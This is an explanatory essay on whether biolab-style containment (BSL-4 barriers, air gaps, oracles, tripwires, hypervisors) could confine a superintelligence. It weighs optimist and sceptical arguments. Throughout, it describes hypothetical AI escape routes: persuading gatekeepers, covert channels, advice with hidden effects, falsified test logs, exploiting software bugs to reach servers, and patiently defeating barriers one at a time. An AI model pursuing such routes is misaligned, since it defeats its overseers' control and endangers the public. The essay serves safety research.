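# Could a facility as secure as a high-containment biolab hold a superintelligence?

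## What a high-containment laboratory does and what confining an AI would mean

AI containment, also called confinement or boxing, means running an AI system under restrictions that keep the system and its effects within a chosen boundary. Most of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one yet. If somebody does, they will probably want to study and use it before they know whether they can trust it, and they will need somewhere to keep it in the meantime.

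Containment restricts what an AI can do without changing its aims, much as a sealed room confines a virus without making it milder. Alignment means making those aims fit what the AI's makers or humanity want. A perfectly aligned system would not need containment.

The obvious model for confining a superintelligence is a laboratory that handles Ebola, where staff work with a lethal virus every day, keep it contained and go home in the evening. The AI company Anthropic named its graded safety standards, the AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels that such laboratories follow.

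### The four biosafety levels

The biosafety levels come from a manual that two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health, have maintained since 1984. The current version, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, centers on a risk assessment of each experiment. The manual is advisory, but federal inspectors use its recommendations alongside binding regulations when they check laboratories that hold the most dangerous biological agents.

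Each level keeps the requirements of the one below and adds more. At biosafety level 1 (BSL-1), people work on an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*. BSL-2 covers moderate hazards, such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, the example in a CDC training lesson. BSL-2 laboratories have doors that close and lock by themselves, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for anything likely to splash. BSL-3 is for microbes that can kill people who breathe them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. According to ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a US government guide, BSL-3 laboratories also have controlled airflow, so that air moves from the corridor into the laboratory and not back. BSL-4, the strictest level, is for viruses such as Ebola and Marburg, which often kill and have usually had no vaccine or treatment.

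BSL-4 is also used for microbes that are related to known deadly ones and whose risk of transmission is unknown, according to the *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, a biosafety association. Under the guidance in Florida State University's *BSL-4*, researchers keep such microbes at that level until they have enough data to decide whether a lower one is sufficient. It would be reasonable to treat a newly trained AI whose abilities nobody has measured the same way.

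### The barriers, from the inside out

An older edition of the CDC manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, lists five known routes of laboratory infection: needles and other sharp objects, splashes, swallowing, animal bites, and breathing in an aerosol, a mist of particles too fine to notice. The first four are easy to detect but account for less than a fifth of reported infections. Aerosols probably cause many of the rest, which is why so much BSL-4 engineering concerns air.

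The barrier nearest the microbe keeps it off the worker's skin and out of their lungs. In a cabinet laboratory, the microbe stays inside a Class III cabinet, a gas-tight box with built-in gloves. Air enters the cabinet through one HEPA filter, which traps fine particles, and leaves through two in a row. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Cabinet Laboratories* also requires workers to wear disposable gloves under the cabinet's own, in case one tears. In a suit laboratory, the worker wears a sealed one-piece suit. Filtered air keeps the suit at a higher pressure than the room, so if the suit rips, air blows out rather than in. The program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Suit Laboratories* still requires staff to handle infectious material inside a cabinet or a similar device.

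The room around all this protects everyone outside it. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a sealed shell that insects and animals cannot get through, and pipes that cross the shell need two devices in a row to prevent backflow. Fans keep the room at a lower pressure than its surroundings, so a leak draws air inwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Core Laboratories* requires spare exhaust fans, an interlock that prevents the pressure from reversing, and emergency power that starts automatically. In suit laboratories, outgoing air passes through two HEPA filters.

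Waste could carry a microbe out without infecting any of the staff. Solid waste goes through an autoclave, a steam steriliser set into the wall with a door on each side; the outer door will not open until the cycle has finished. Equipment that steam would ruin goes through a tank of disinfectant or a fumigation chamber. Staff treat liquid waste, preferably with heat, before it enters the sewer. (Water from the personal showers and toilets may go down the drain untreated.)

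A worker leaving a suit laboratory passes through a chemical shower that cleans the suit, an inner changing room, a personal shower and then an outer changing room. These steps remove contamination from clothing and skin but do nothing about an infection that has already taken hold, so the laboratory also needs medical surveillance of its staff and access to a place where doctors can isolate and treat them.

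High-containment laboratories also restrict who gets in. US law, in eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, bars anyone from access to the listed agents until the Attorney General has completed a security risk assessment of them and the government has approved them. The approval lasts at most three years. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Laboratories* (2021) adds a log of everyone who enters and leaves, and makes the supervisor responsible for ensuring that staff are highly proficient. The program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* requires staff who work with the most dangerous agents to report problems in themselves and in each other.

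All of this takes considerable resources. When a staff member described the Australian Animal Health Laboratory in Geelong at a workshop, it had 60 full-time engineers and 15,000 square metres of laboratory space, of which only 100 square metres, plus two animal rooms, were BSL-4. The National Academies' *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2012) also records that Australia's domestic security service cleared the staff, that they could not live on farms, and that residents within five kilometres could not keep cloven-hoofed animals. The farm and livestock rules extended containment well beyond the site by keeping potential hosts away from any animal virus that escaped.

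Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth: several barriers in a row, so that one failure is not enough for an escape. If each of three barriers fails on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together on one day in a billion. But a single cause can make several barriers fail. A power cut could stop every fan at once, which is why the emergency supply starts automatically. The CDC's older manual ranks carelessness as the most serious concern because it can compromise any safeguard. High-containment laboratories do have accidents, but a superintelligence might also search for a fault that would defeat every barrier at once, which a virus never does.

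### From the laboratory to the data centre

In a data centre, the closest counterpart to the pathogen is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the AI. Like a virus in a freezer, they do nothing while stored on a disk, and they become active only when computers run them. The other parts of the laboratory also have counterparts, some closer than others.

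| BSL-4 laboratory | Data centre | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Model weights, and the program running on them | Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so nothing goes missing |
| Air | Network connections | Workers need air; a computer can run without a network |
| Sealed shell | Guarded building, locked machine room, restricted software | The AI may understand the software better than its authors do |
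| Suit or cabinet | Limits on what staff read and how they may reply | Staff must take in an answer in order to use it |
| Waste | Old drives, logs, answers | Staff can shred a drive, but the answers are the product |
| Shower on leaving | Searches for storage devices | A search finds a drive and misses an idea |

A data centre can cut off its network connections more completely than a laboratory can cut off its air supply. A laboratory needs ventilation, so its designers have to filter the air, whereas operators can run a computer with no network connection to the outside world, an arrangement called an air gap.

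The comparison starts to fail when it comes to communication. BSL-4 inspectors check that a laboratory has links to the outside, and the core checklist gives voice, fax and computer as examples. These links make the laboratory safer because a virus such as Ebola cannot escape through them, but an AI could possibly escape through any of them.

Biologists can also make a sample harmless while keeping it useful. Living material may leave BSL-4 only inside two sealed containers, and nobody may open the inner one outside BSL-4 unless a tested method, such as gamma irradiation, has inactivated the contents. The laboratory must hold its own data showing that the method works. It is hard to see an equivalent for a superintelligence's advice on, say, economic policy, because the content that makes the advice useful is also what could do the damage. A formal mathematical proof is an easier case because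 a simple program can check it, whoever or whatever wrote it.

### Three things that could get out

An AI has escaped if a copy of it runs outside its operators' control. It has also, in effect, escaped if the original stays in place but has unwanted influence on the outside world. A facility would therefore have to contain copies of the AI, its influence through machines, and its influence through people.

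An escaped copy of the AI is the closest parallel to a leaked virus. Its weights have to leave the facility over a network or on a storage device, and then someone or something has to run them on suitable computers. Guards, searches and an air gap directly address the first step.

An AI could affect things beyond its own computers without copying itself elsewhere. It could break into other systems or send them instructions if it had a network connection, and it could do physical work if it controlled laboratory robots. Operators commonly run such a system in a sandbox, a restricted software environment meant to keep a program from affecting other systems. An air gap removes the network connection but not the robots, so a strict facility would have to remove those as well.

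Influence through people and answers is the hardest of the three to picture as a leak, because everything may look normal. Running the AI is useful only if someone reads what it produces. That reader is a gatekeeper, as is anyone with the power to release the system. The AI might persuade a gatekeeper to help it. Or it might supply a design that works as promised but also does something its readers don't notice, and they would carry it out of the building themselves. The closest equivalent in biology is an infected worker who feels well and leaves through the showers as usual. Doctors can test that worker's blood, but no comparable test exists for whether an AI has persuaded a gatekeeper to help it.

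### Keeping an AI in and keeping thieves out

Biologists distinguish between two kinds of safety, biosafety and biosecurity. The EU CBRN CoE (2024), a European Union initiative on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, puts accidental exposure and release under biosafety, and theft, misuse and intentional release under biosecurity. The World Health Organization's guide applies biosecurity to equipment, information and technology as well as microbes, according to Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments*.

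Much of the security work on AI resembles biosecurity in that it aims to prevent theft. Researchers at the think tank RAND, for example, designed the top level of their security scale, Security Level 5 (SL5), to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. Locked doors and vetted staff help against both thieves and an escaping AI, but a facility can be protected against one and not the other. A company could keep its weights in a vault that no foreign intelligence service can enter and still act on whatever the model recommends, while another could disconnect its model from every network but leave the building unlocked. A thief also has to get past the staff from outside, whereas a confined AI is already inside and the staff bring it questions.

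### The question and its three answers

Can any achievable level of security confine a system far more capable than its operators, for how long, and while people are using it?

Containment would be fairly easy if nobody needed to use the AI. The operators could switch off the computers, put the weights on a drive and lock it away. The research centre at Franceville in Gabon did much the same with its stored viruses. Its representative told the National Academies workshop that only three people knew the code to the BSL-4 freezer. But a superintelligence locked in storage can't help cure diseases. To use it, people have to read its answers, and the more its owners want to use it, the more answers and readers there will be.

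The longer confinement lasts, the more likely a breach becomes. A facility with a 5 percent chance of a breach each year has about a 40 percent chance of at least one breach over ten years. One breach might be enough, since a copy of the AI that gets out can make more copies.

There are three main answers in the debate. Optimists say a sealed facility could hold a superintelligence, because even a very clever program can act only through the channels its builders leave open. Opponents say no facility could, because a system so much more capable than its operators would find a flaw they had not thought of, in either the machines or the people. Others say containment is worth having but only gives people time, which they would have to use to work on alignment or to decide not to build a superintelligence at all.

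## The case that a sealed facility could hold a superintelligence

However clever a program is, it runs on a physical machine, and it can change something outside that machine only if a signal gets out. The signal might go down a cable, drive a robot arm or appear as text on a screen that someone reads. Any machine has a finite number of these channels, and its builders can remove most of them and narrow the rest. Intelligence helps a program decide what to send, but the program still can't send data through a cable that isn't there.

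Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They want engineers to model machines precisely enough to prove that certain actions cannot occur, and they expect AI to make such proofs easier to produce. They think a malicious AI would very likely find and exploit a weakness where no proof of safety exists, so they would not trust a facility just because its builders couldn't think of a way out.

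Other optimists argue only that the builders would have a large advantage. *Why Isn't AI Containment the Primary AI Safety Strategy*, a February 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the people who build the facility also set the rules. It is answering a common objection that confining a superintelligence is like playing chess against a vastly stronger opponent. The post compares the builders to a player with a king and three rooks facing a lone king, a position from which a beginner can beat a world champion. The reviewer Brian Clegg, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that people can always cut the electricity, at the power station if necessary. Cutting the power works only while the AI is all in one place, and sealing the facility is meant to keep it there.

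*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that even a proof would settle the matter, because it would rest on current physics, which scientists sometimes revise. A likelier problem is that the builders' description of their own machine leaves something out, because they may not see all of its parts the way a chess player sees every piece on the board.

The weak form of the physical argument is that people could hold a superintelligence they never consult. If it runs in a sealed room with no network, robots or screen, it has almost no way to affect the outside world, and the claim looks sound as long as the builders have found every channel through which it could. The strong form is that people could hold a superintelligence while using it. That requires an open channel to the reader, and physics limits how much information can pass through the channel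 but not how that information affects the reader.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied how to seal off programs since long before modern AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. For example, a firm might want to use a stranger's payroll program without the stranger learning the firm's salaries.

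Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. The program might write to storage that an outsider can read. It might encode information in a legitimate channel, such as the amount it bills for its services. Or it might use a covert channel, one that nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on how busy the computer is.

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must keep nothing from one use to the next. If it also never calls another program, it can't leak. Lampson called this total isolation and thought it impractical, because programs need the operating system, and even innocent-looking requests to it can carry information. He therefore let a confined program call others if each is either trusted or confined too. The customer must also decide in advance what goes into every legitimate and covert channel. The bill works like a purchase order, where the customer states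 the price and the seller can refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system must make the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or adding dummy activity. The equivalent for an AI would be a machine that takes the same time and draws the same power whatever the AI is computing.

Lampson found the number of channels surprisingly large, "but certainly not infinite", and wanted designers to list and block every one. But he doubted that any rigorous method could produce a complete list for even a moderately complex system.

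Since full enforcement may take too many resources, he proposed a less demanding option, accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. At one bit per second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250,000 years to leak, so a limit like that would protect the weights. It would do very little to stop a request for help, because a thousand-word message would take about 13 hours.

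Lampson defended something close to the strong claim for ordinary software, since his customer uses the program and reads its output. But he assumed that the customer was on the safe side of the boundary. He set aside the risk that the program might do its job badly. He saw no general technical solution to that risk short of certifying the program, but noted that a cheated customer would at least have the wrong output as evidence. People who act on a superintelligence's plan might not recognise the evidence until it was too late. In *The AI containment problem*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies Lampson's rules to AI, but thinks secure long-term confinement is unlikely, though a good protocol might give researchers a little more time.

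### Bostrom's boxes and the oracle

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates methods that limit what an AI can do from methods that shape its goals. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), a paper better known for an impossibility proof, lists the limiting methods as boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires.

Boxing can be physical or informational. Physical containment encloses the AI and removes any device it could use to act on the world. John Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports that Bostrom has few objections beyond the fact that it makes the AI less useful and may lull people into a false sense of security. For instance, computers emit radio signals, so the enclosure may have to be a Faraday cage, which blocks them. That channel is easy to overlook, and there may be others that nobody has mentioned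 yet.

Informational containment restricts what the AI learns and what it can tell anyone. In the most extreme version, the AI would receive typed questions and reply only yes or no. Bostrom is more sceptical of this kind of containment because he thinks any interaction with a human compromises the isolation, even when both kinds are used together. He comes close to accepting the weak claim but doubts the strong one.

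Stunting means giving the AI slow hardware or very little data. The handicap has to be severe enough that the AI can't overcome it, but not so severe that the AI is no smarter than ordinary software. Restricting the AI to one subject, such as peptide chemistry, may help less than it seems to, because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from a narrow set of facts. Tripwires shut the project down if they detect an attempt to breach containment, a sudden gain in ability or a suspicious change in the AI's internal processing. Bostrom considers them useful during development, but expects developers would lose patience if tripwires kept stopping their work.

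In the incentive method, the builders would make the AI value a set of secret codes above everything else, lock the codes away and hand them over one at a time while it cooperates. The first code gives the AI 99 percent of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives 99 percent of what remains, and so on. Suppose the risk of losing the next code is less than 1 percent if the AI cooperates and at least 2 percent if it misbehaves, and an AI caught misbehaving gets nothing more. Cooperating is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 percent, of everything the AI could still gain. Misbehaving is worth at most 98 percent, even if success would bring the AI everything it wants, so the AI cooperates, though the margin is small.

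But the builders must first give the AI exactly that aim, which is an alignment problem. Bostrom also points out that the AI might distrust the people holding the codes and take dangerous steps to protect its supply.

The best-known proposal for a boxed AI that people could still use is the oracle, which acts on the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examine it in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Everything except the answers is sealed in, and some versions also limit their length. The design assumes that people can read the answers and act on them safely, which is what the strong claim has to establish. Armstrong and his coauthors don't take this for granted, and after examining several methods of control they find that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

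### Containers for testing

Researchers have to run a new AI to find out what it can do. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, point out that even testing whether an AI is safe to test may be unsafe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental tasks about as well as a person.) They imagine an AI whose only aim is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. It sharply raises its score by exploiting bugs in the game, as human players have done. It then uses more bugs to escape the simulated console and reach the server that runs it, where it may discover the internet and other games of Mario with low scores.

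To prevent this kind of thing, they want a container that meets six requirements:

- It has no channels in or out that the developers did not intend.
- The AI cannot alter the logs, so researchers see what it really computed and not what it would like them to see.
- Automatic checks stop the AI if it probes its container, and the AI can neither remove these checks nor study them closely.
- Researchers can repeat a run with the same inputs and get the same result.
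- After each test, they can restore the hardware to a clean state.
- Tests running at the same time cannot communicate with each other.

An air gap helps with the first requirement but does almost nothing for the others. An AI without network access could still falsify its own test results, and its operators might then connect it to a network themselves.

Babcock and colleagues would use several layers of containment, with alarms to give the developers time to shut the AI down before it broke through them all. They call a measure light if it burdens developers little, medium if it noticeably slows their work, and heavy if it severely limits what they can do with the AI, such as allowing only a few multiple-choice questions. They thought light measures were enough for the AI of 2016, but unlikely to be enough for an AI that could improve itself.

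The same three researchers acknowledge the limits of this approach in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). Every major sandboxing product they looked at had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think that any of these products would ever withstand an intelligence greater than ours. They agree with the critics that containment is not a long-term solution, but value it as a tool for testing AI until developers have built one that doesn't need a container. They support a temporary version of the strong claim, in which people can study an AI in a box for a while if the box is much better than anything on sale.

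### Two designs from 2025

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) address the strong claim in *Guillotine*, which describes a system for containing an AI that is already serving customers and may be studying its container for a way out. The system is a hypervisor, a layer of software and hardware that controls what another program can reach. The AI runs on its own processors, which have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. To use a network or a disk, the AI must send a request that the hypervisor can carry out or refuse. The hypervisor can also pause the AI, read its memory and cut its power.

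The design has six levels of isolation. At the first, the AI works normally under supervision. The second restricts its inputs and outputs, the third closes all its channels but leaves it on for inspection, and the fourth disconnects the power and network. The fifth damages the cables, so someone would have to replace them before the AI could run again. The sixth destroys the equipment by fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse. If the supervisor and the administrators' console lose contact with each other, the system goes offline automatically.

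In the design proposed by Mickens and colleagues, seven administrators control the console. Loosening the AI's confinement takes five votes and tightening it takes three. An AI that had won over four administrators still could not get its restrictions relaxed, and the other three could tighten them. Mickens and colleagues also want in-person inspections, like those under nuclear treaties, partly to check that the AI has not persuaded a technician to add new hardware.

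This is a serious defence against an AI that tries to break out or bribe its guards, but a weaker one against an AI that gives harmful advice and otherwise behaves perfectly. A detector has to recognise misbehaviour before the isolation level goes up, so the strong claim depends on the detector, which is the least specified part of Guillotine. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a trusted component and mostly leave its workings open. They suggest some methods, such as filtering the AI's answers or altering its internal activity, but none of them comes with a guarantee.

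*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) avoids the problem of the human reader by having superintelligences check one another instead. Several very different superintelligences would be kept in separate boxes, unable to communicate with people or directly with each other. Through a shared interface, they would submit proofs that they are aligned and judge one another's proofs. Negozio compares this to a professor who separates students claiming to have missed an exam because of a flat tyre and asks each of them which tyre it was. If they are lying and can't confer, their answers will probably differ. An AI would be released once its proof had passed and its own judgements had earned it a good reputation.

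The protocol depends on the weak claim being true, but Negozio assumes this without arguing for it. How to build the boxes is out of scope, as is how to make the superintelligences different enough that they don't all tell the same lie. The isolation is also less complete than it looks, because the decision to release an AI is itself an output of the sealed system, and may be the most dangerous one.

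### The argument from partial success

The LessWrong post that compared containment to a chess endgame also argues that imperfect containment is a better bet than imperfect alignment. A container that fails after five years still gives people five years to work on the problem, whereas an AI released with aims that are almost right could still be catastrophic.

The post's author defends, at least at first, the strong claim that a sealed facility could hold a superintelligence. The facility would hold an oracle, an AI that gives scientists text and images. Staff would work in shifts, train to resist persuasion and have no power to release the AI. The author answers the objection that a sealed AI is useless by arguing that this one could still earn its owners hundreds of billions of dollars.

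Alexey Turchin, a researcher who had published his own plan for confining an AI, answered in the comments. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) models the best possible box on the safety engineering of a nuclear plant, with four levels of defence: safe design, active monitoring, barriers against escape and measures to limit the damage outside. According to a short summary of the paper, such a box could have a good chance of working if both the AI's intelligence and the number of times people used it were limited. Turchin added in his comment that most of the ideas would probably not work now, because so many copies of each model are in use and some models' weights are open to anyone.

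The author conceded that people should probably avoid superintelligence and stick to human-level AI, but still asked how a superintelligence in a good enough box would be so dangerous, and thought the box would buy time even in the worst case. Turchin replied that the only use for a superintelligence is as a weapon against other superintelligences, since a much less capable AI could solve ageing and space exploration. If he is right, hardly anyone would have a reason to build one and keep it sealed.

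Partial containment gives people more time, but the contrast with alignment is less sharp than the post suggests. When a container fails with a misaligned AI inside, the result is the same catastrophe that imperfect alignment threatens, only later. The delay helps if people use it well and nobody else builds an uncontained AI in the meantime. *Superintelligence 13* raises the worry that someone else will build one, and compares boxing to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for something better. It adds that a boxed AI might itself help bring about a more stable situation.

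In another LessWrong discussion, Reuven Falkovich asks why people treat containment as impossible but alignment as solvable. If a superintelligence could escape in ways nobody has thought of, Falkovich argues, it could just as well be misaligned in such ways. Jay Bailey answers that containment assumes an AI that wants to get out against its operators' wishes, whereas a successfully aligned AI would not be working against them.

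## The case that no facility could hold it

Some opponents of containment treat the ability to escape as part of the definition of superintelligence. *On Controllability of AI* collects several such statements, including that superhuman intelligences are "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints". But a definition can't establish whether a particular building would hold a superintelligence, which could still lack a physical means of getting through a concrete wall.

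The opponents have three better arguments: a superintelligence might escape by a route the builders never imagined, barriers might fail together, and there are things no program can predict.

### Routes nobody thought of

Builders can block only the routes they think of, and a superintelligence would presumably think of more. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and safely examine and use their results.

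Vinge asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner take about five minutes outside, and an eight-hour working day outside gives the prisoner more than 900 years to think.

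The prisoner is also an easy case, because the prisoner's only advantage is speed. Vinge called this weak superhumanity and expected strong superhumanity to be profoundly different. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not reach a single human insight in a thousand years.

A speed ratio of a million has some basis in hardware. According to *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), modern transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. But an AI may need an enormous number of switching operations for each thought, so the real advantage could be much smaller. The operators can also pause the machine between questions or run it on slower hardware, though a pause does not undo the thinking that has already gone into an answer.

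A harder problem for Vinge's argument is that more time to think does not by itself provide information. His prisoner grew up among people like the masters and already knows how houses and locks work. Someone who had never seen a lock would have to experiment with it, and each attempt would take time in the outside world and might alert the guards. An AI trained on a large share of human writing is probably closer to Vinge's prisoner, but it may know little about the particular facility that holds it, and the builders have good reason to withhold those details.

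Vinge's prisoner also escapes by giving advice. The thought experiment therefore challenges the strong claim, that people could hold a superintelligence while using it, but not the weak claim, that they could hold one in a sealed machine that nobody consults.

*Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, a LessWrong post, makes the general argument more exact by separating options that humans could not have thought of from options that humans cannot recognise as a problem even while the AI is pursuing them. Builders can't rule out an escape route they haven't foreseen, but the facility may still hold if using that route sets off an alarm. The argument is therefore most worrying when humans can neither foresee a route nor recognise it in use. The post describes this difficulty as the central reason that people who work on alignment have been sceptical of boxing, and quotes Bostrom's verdict on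 a superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out".

A circuit-design experiment provides a physical example of an unforeseen route. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce an oscillating circuit with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the best scorers. The algorithm sometimes produced a radio instead, which picked up signals from nearby computers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story and quotes Bird and Layzell's conclusion that such a process will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that affects the circuit.

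The result is more worrying because nothing in that process was intelligent or trying to deceive anyone. But the experimenters had deliberately dropped the constraints that engineers use to keep circuits predictable, and a facility's designers would add as many as they could. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can have channels missing from its designers' description of it. Whether a particular facility has such a channel depends a great deal on how complicated the facility is. A computer with one cable and a power supply has fewer places for an unknown channel than a data centre does.

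Builders would gain a lot if they could close every route. *Option control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an AI with no option offering a real chance of taking over would not take over, whatever its motives. People would still have to get useful work out of it. The post adds that discussions of alignment often assume such control is unrealistic for a superintelligence, and it examines the different ways of reaching that view.

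### Why the odds do not multiply

The usual safeguard against a missed escape route is defence in depth. If three barriers each fail on 1 percent of days, and the failures are independent, all three will fail on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years.

The full rule for combining the three chances is

P(all three fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has) × P(third fails, given that both others have).

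The figure of one in a million comes from using 0.01 for every term, which is correct only if the failure of one barrier makes the failure of the others no more likely. That assumption is reasonable for a worn seal and a blown fuse, but not when a single agent is looking for a way through all three barriers. An AI that gets past the first may have found a mistake that the builders repeated in the others. If the second and third terms rise to 0.5, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or one in 400, which is 2,500 times the original figure.

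*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the mistake with a computer's password file. A programmer encrypts the file and hides the key, then encrypts that key and hides a second one, and continues until there are seven keys in seven places. But a thief who has found the first two has probably discovered a way to read the disk directly, and will find the other five the same way. Each hiding place also needs its own code, any of which might contain the bug that lets the thief in.

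Even if the barriers fail independently, a patient agent can get through them one at a time. The figure of 2,700 years assumes that all three must fail on the same day. An AI that could keep its progress would wait about 100 days for each barrier to fail, and would be out in less than a year. Lampson's scheme and the container that Babcock and colleagues describe both have a rule that nothing the program does in one session should survive into the next, and this is a good reason for it.

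The 1 percent may also be the wrong number, because failure rates usually come from accidents, and a system that almost never fails by accident may still fail against an attack. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a hypothetical program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, somebody feeding it a billion random inputs a second would not see it misbehave before the end of the universe. An adversary who understood the program might work out one of the bad inputs and type it in.

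The multiplication is valid in one case, when 1 percent is the chance that a barrier has any flaw at all and the builders' mistakes are independent. Then only one facility in a million has flaws in all three barriers. In the others, at least one barrier is sound, and an AI can't get through it however long it searches. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* concedes that an attacker's intelligence doesn't matter against a system with no way to misbehave. But the same engineers often design all the barriers, using the same assumptions and suppliers, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. And 1 percent would be a remarkably low figure for software, given what Babcock and colleagues found when they looked at sandboxes.

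Turchin makes a larger calculation of this kind. His plan contains about 30 measures, and he supposes that each would fail 90 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4 percent. But if an AI that had beaten ten of them could beat the rest by the same methods, the chance would be about 35 percent. Turchin himself does not rely on the calculation for a superintelligence. He concludes that the whole system might hold an AI of roughly human level, and guesses that an AI equal to more than a thousand people working together could break most of the defences.

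Extra barriers can even do harm if they consist of people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this might make the plants less secure, because every new guard is also a new insider. In a reply, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn agreed that the number of guards needs careful thought, but argued that Sagan's reasoning does not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

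Much the same is true of barriers around an AI. A one-in-400 chance of failure is far worse than one in a million but still better than the one in 100 that a single barrier would give. Yudkowsky's dialogue accepts extra barriers as backups but argues for one main defence that should work on its own. It compares a row of weak barriers to 20 amateur codes applied one after another, which an intern at the US National Security Agency would crack in an afternoon.

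A better approach is to remove the thing that needs protecting. For example, a computer can store a one-way hash of a password, a scrambled version that can be used to check the password but not recover it, so a thief who reads the file still can't log in. By the same reasoning, having no network is a much better defence than putting five filters on one, so the argument against defence in depth partly supports the optimists' air gap.

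Optimists also reply that physical limits constrain any agent, however intelligent. *The Power of Intelligence*, a LessWrong post, argues against the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, because an AI must obey the laws of physics however much computing power it has. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* predicts that improvements in software, chip design and chip production will all level off eventually, perhaps long before they reach those limits.

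Physical limits rule out some attacks. No computer could try all 10^2400 inputs in Yudkowsky's example, so an attacker would have to find a bad one by understanding the program. But an AI could fall far short of any physical limit and still outwit every engineer on the site. A limit helps the builders when they build it into the containment, for example by installing no cable or one that carries only one bit per second.

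### A proof about prediction

The third argument rests on a mathematical proof. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper by the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues, proves that no program can always tell whether another program will harm people. The proof relies on a result about the halting problem that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

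Alfonseca and colleagues define a function called Harm(R, D). R is a program and D is its input, which for a superintelligence might describe the state of the world. Harm(R, D) must always finish. It must return TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not. The proof supposes that somebody has written such a function and shows that this leads to a contradiction:

1. Take any program T and any input I. The aim is to find out whether T halts when it runs on I.
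2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to run a routine that harms humans.
3. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T halts, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm, with T and I as the input. If the result is TRUE, T halts. If it is FALSE, T never halts.
5. The same method works for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

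To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program an ordinary computer can, and that it can harm humans. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to compute Harm, so they conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem.

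The proof is valid, but it uses an odd definition of containment, which requires a controller to block harmful programs while letting harmless ones run. A BSL-4 laboratory doesn't need to predict what a virus will do, because it keeps in every virus, including harmless ones and ones that nobody understands. A controller that blocked every program would be trivial to write and would satisfy anyone who cared only about safety, but it would fail the paper's definition because it would also block harmless programs.

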